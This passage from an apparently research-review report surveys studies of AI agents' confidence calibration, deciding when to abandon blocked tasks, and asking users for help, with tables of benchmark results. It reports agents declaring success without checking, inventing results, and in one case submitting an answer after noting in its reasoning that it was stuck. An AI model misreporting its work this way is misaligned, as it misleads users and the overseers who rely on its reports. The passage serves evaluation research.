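| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

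All the mean estimates were at least 20 points too high. Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures, and AUROC was slightly lower afterwards than before for all three. The differences may be due to chance, since each model had only 22 to 35 successes and the interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking work reassures the reviewer. In one task, on a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a setting. After seeing the finished change, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed the tests.

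Searching for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but it didn't always help the models tell successful tasks from failed ones. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both (0.11 for successful tasks and 0.12 for failed ones). Ordinary recalibration brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated estimates must be close to 35% for every task, much like agent B's constant 0.8. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed tasks than for successful ones, which suggests that the search helped them tell the two apart, although neither difference was statistically significant.

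Confidence fell during the task. Claude's mean estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by which point it was too low. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. The estimates fell about equally in runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed, so the drop was hardly useful as a warning of failure.

Asking for confidence may also change how the agent works. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average success across five benchmarks and five models fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the instructions about uncertainty became more elaborate. The drop is small, and an evaluator can avoid any such effect by copying the session at each checkpoint and asking for confidence only in the copy.

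### Calibration by checkpoint

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which measures the calibration of estimates made during a task. At each checkpoint, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. The evaluator pairs each estimate with the task's final result, groups the pairs by stated probability and computes the error as for ordinary ECE. A task with 40 checkpoints contributes 40 pairs, all with the same result, so confidence intervals again require resampling whole tasks.

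Pooling all checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and always states a 50% chance of success. Sixty tasks are easy and finish by step 20, 55 of them successfully. The other 40 are hard and still running at step 40, and six eventually succeed.

| Checkpoint | Tasks still running | Stated probability | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
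| Step 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.15 | +0.35 |
| Both pooled | 140 checkpoints | 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.02 |

The pooled error is only 0.02, but the agent is far too confident at step 40. By then the easy tasks have finished, so the ones still running are harder than average. The same happened in ALFWorld, where Qwen3.5-9B took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of task, but took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time on the hardest. An agent can therefore become overconfident by keeping the same estimate as the steps add up.

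Lin and colleagues tested four models, two on HotpotQA and two on ALFWorld. In HotpotQA, an agent looks up articles to answer a question in at most six steps. The limit in ALFWorld is 50 steps. Each gap in the table is the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. The last column compares the AUROC of the stated probability with that of a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone.

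| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | Better at ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | Stated probability (0.591 against 0.562) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | Stated probability (baseline 0.495) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | Step number (0.755 against 0.533) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | Step number (0.768 against 0.293) |

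All four models were overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late gap rests on only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, a single correction fitted to all checkpoints together cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028. The late gaps hardly changed, so someone who looked only at the pooled error would think the correction had solved the problem.

The agents' estimates for single steps were wrong in a different way from their estimates for whole tasks. Late in ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was 0.31 too low for individual actions and 0.42 too high for the whole task. Measuring one kind of confidence therefore doesn't show how far to trust the other.

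These results seem to conflict with the finding of Kaddour and colleagues that confidence and overconfidence both fall during a task. The two studies used different tasks, models and checkpoints. Kaddour and colleagues placed their checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of each finished run, so every checkpoint includes all 100 tasks. Lin and colleagues used step numbers, so short runs are missing from later checkpoints. Step numbers are better for testing a live warning, because the number of steps taken is known during a run but the share of the task completed is not.

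### What the step number can predict

The baseline in the last column is a logistic regression fitted to labelled runs, with no information about what the agent saw or did. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked the runs better than the baseline, but Qwen's small advantage was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step-number baseline was clearly better. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so a supervisor who trusted its stated confidence would have tended to intervene in the wrong runs.

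Recalibration made Llama's pooled error almost zero, but its AUROC only rose to 0.498. The correction had changed nearly every estimate to the average success rate.

The baseline may use only information available when it makes its prediction. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded in 77% of three-step runs and 13% of runs that reached the six-step limit. Adding each run's final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but the final length is unknown while the agent is still working.

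The ALFWorld results come from small open models. Gemini, the only frontier model, ran only the short task. Its stated confidence ranked those runs better than the step number did, so a strong model's confidence might also do so on long tasks.

### The evidence from graphical interfaces

Neither Kaddour and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested agents that use a graphical interface. The closest evidence concerns whether such agents can tell whether a task is finished. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares screen-based agents with agents that use text commands on 440 tasks. It reports that the screen-based agents often took a plausible series of steps and declared success without checking that the file existed or the change was saved.

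*Are We Done Yet?* (2025) describes this error and the opposite one, in which an agent completes a task, fails to notice and carries on. It tests a separate model that judges whether a task is complete, using 1,260 tasks in 42 macOS applications. The judge was right up to 73% of the time, and using it raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% relative to their earlier level. The 73% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of attempts were complete, because a judge that labelled every attempt unfinished would score well if most attempts had failed.

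Checking finished work may well be harder on a screen than in code. The reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study could read every changed line, but a computer-use agent may have only its last few screenshots. In the earlier mail example, the inbox looks the same whether the agent deleted the message or archived it.

An evaluator could run the missing experiment on a benchmark such as OSWorld, which already checks whole tasks with scripts. At fixed step numbers, the evaluator would copy the session, ask the agent in the copy for its chance of success, and compare these estimates with a baseline that uses only the step number. The agent must continue even when its estimate is low, because stopping would change which tasks reach the later checkpoints.

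### Whether the agent acts on its doubt

In the experiment described at the start of this report, Chen and colleagues found that an agent recognised the obstacle in most blocked tasks but responded correctly in fewer than half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* separates belief from behaviour by measuring them in different sessions. In one, the agent only reads and states the probability that the task is feasible. In the other, it works on the task, and the evaluators score what it does. Feasibility doesn't depend on the agent's skill, so a task can be feasible even if the agent will probably fail it.

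The researchers kept the original feasible tasks and made three kinds of blocked variant. Some lack something the task needs, some have conflicting or incomplete requirements, and some are traps, where the obstacle appears only after the agent has started. For a blocked task, the score has four levels:

- **M0:** the agent identifies the obstacle.
- **M1:** it doesn't invent a result.
- **M2:** it formally abandons the task.
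- **M3:** it abandons the task for the right reason.

The strict score also requires that the agent itself made the decision, because the program around the model can make it instead. In one test, that program wrote every notice of abandonment, and these notices would have earned credit at M2 in 53 of 64 tasks.

Agents with good beliefs did not always behave well. Chen and colleagues ran two automated searches to improve the prompts and control code around GPT-5.5 without changing the model. One search rewarded only correct abandonment, and the other also rewarded completing feasible tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the two resulting agents had beliefs of similar quality (AUROC 0.858 and 0.825), but the first completed 28% of the feasible tasks and the second 59%. Each task was run only once, so these rates are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be only noise.

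The search that rewarded only abandonment raised the strict score from 45% to 94% on the command-line tasks it used, but the score stayed at 25% on new customer-service tasks. None of the agents correctly abandoned any of the 11 new traps, even when the scoring ignored their reasons. This is worrying for computer-use agents, which often discover an obstacle, such as a greyed-out button, only after several steps.

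Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agent changed its judgments when neutrally asked to reconsider. In the customer-service tasks, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgments and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. In the command-line tasks, which used a different measure, it corrected none of its failures and lost 13% of its successes. Asking an agent to reconsider therefore does not reliably correct its mistakes.

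### Asking for help instead of stopping

An agent often doesn't need to abandon a task when one answer from the user would solve the problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents ask for help at the right moments. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of necessary information in each. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent can ask questions of a language model that stands in for a person and supplies the missing information only if a question targets it.

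The score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its score is 14.5%. The table shows results on the database tasks.

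| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.4 rarely asked questions, and Gemini asked many irrelevant ones. No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

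The fall in the pass rate makes the models' judgment look worse than it is, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with 61% recall would resolve all of four independent gaps in only about 14% of attempts. Claude's pass rate is higher partly because a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds.

Trinh and colleagues did not separately ask the agents what they believed, so an agent that asked no questions may have missed the gap, or noticed it and guessed. A language model that classified the failures found both. GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap. In 45% of the failures that the classifier labeled alignment problems, Claude had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

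Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask questions. The researchers rewarded Qwen3 32B with 0.3 for each relevant question, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. Its Ask-F1 and pass rate rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so this transfer needs to be confirmed on a larger set. It also needs to be tested on software with a graphical interface.

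Ask-F1 gives a question the same credit whenever it comes, which would be a serious flaw for computer-use agents. Asking which of two people named Alex should receive a file is useful before the agent sends it and nearly useless afterwards. Lin and colleagues describe the quantity that matters as the advantage of intervening:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene now}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}]$$

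U is the value of the outcome to the user. Two tasks can have the same chance of failure but very different values of A, because a question can still prevent failure in only one of them. An evaluator can estimate A by restoring the same saved state twice, having the agent ask the question in one copy and continue without asking in the other.
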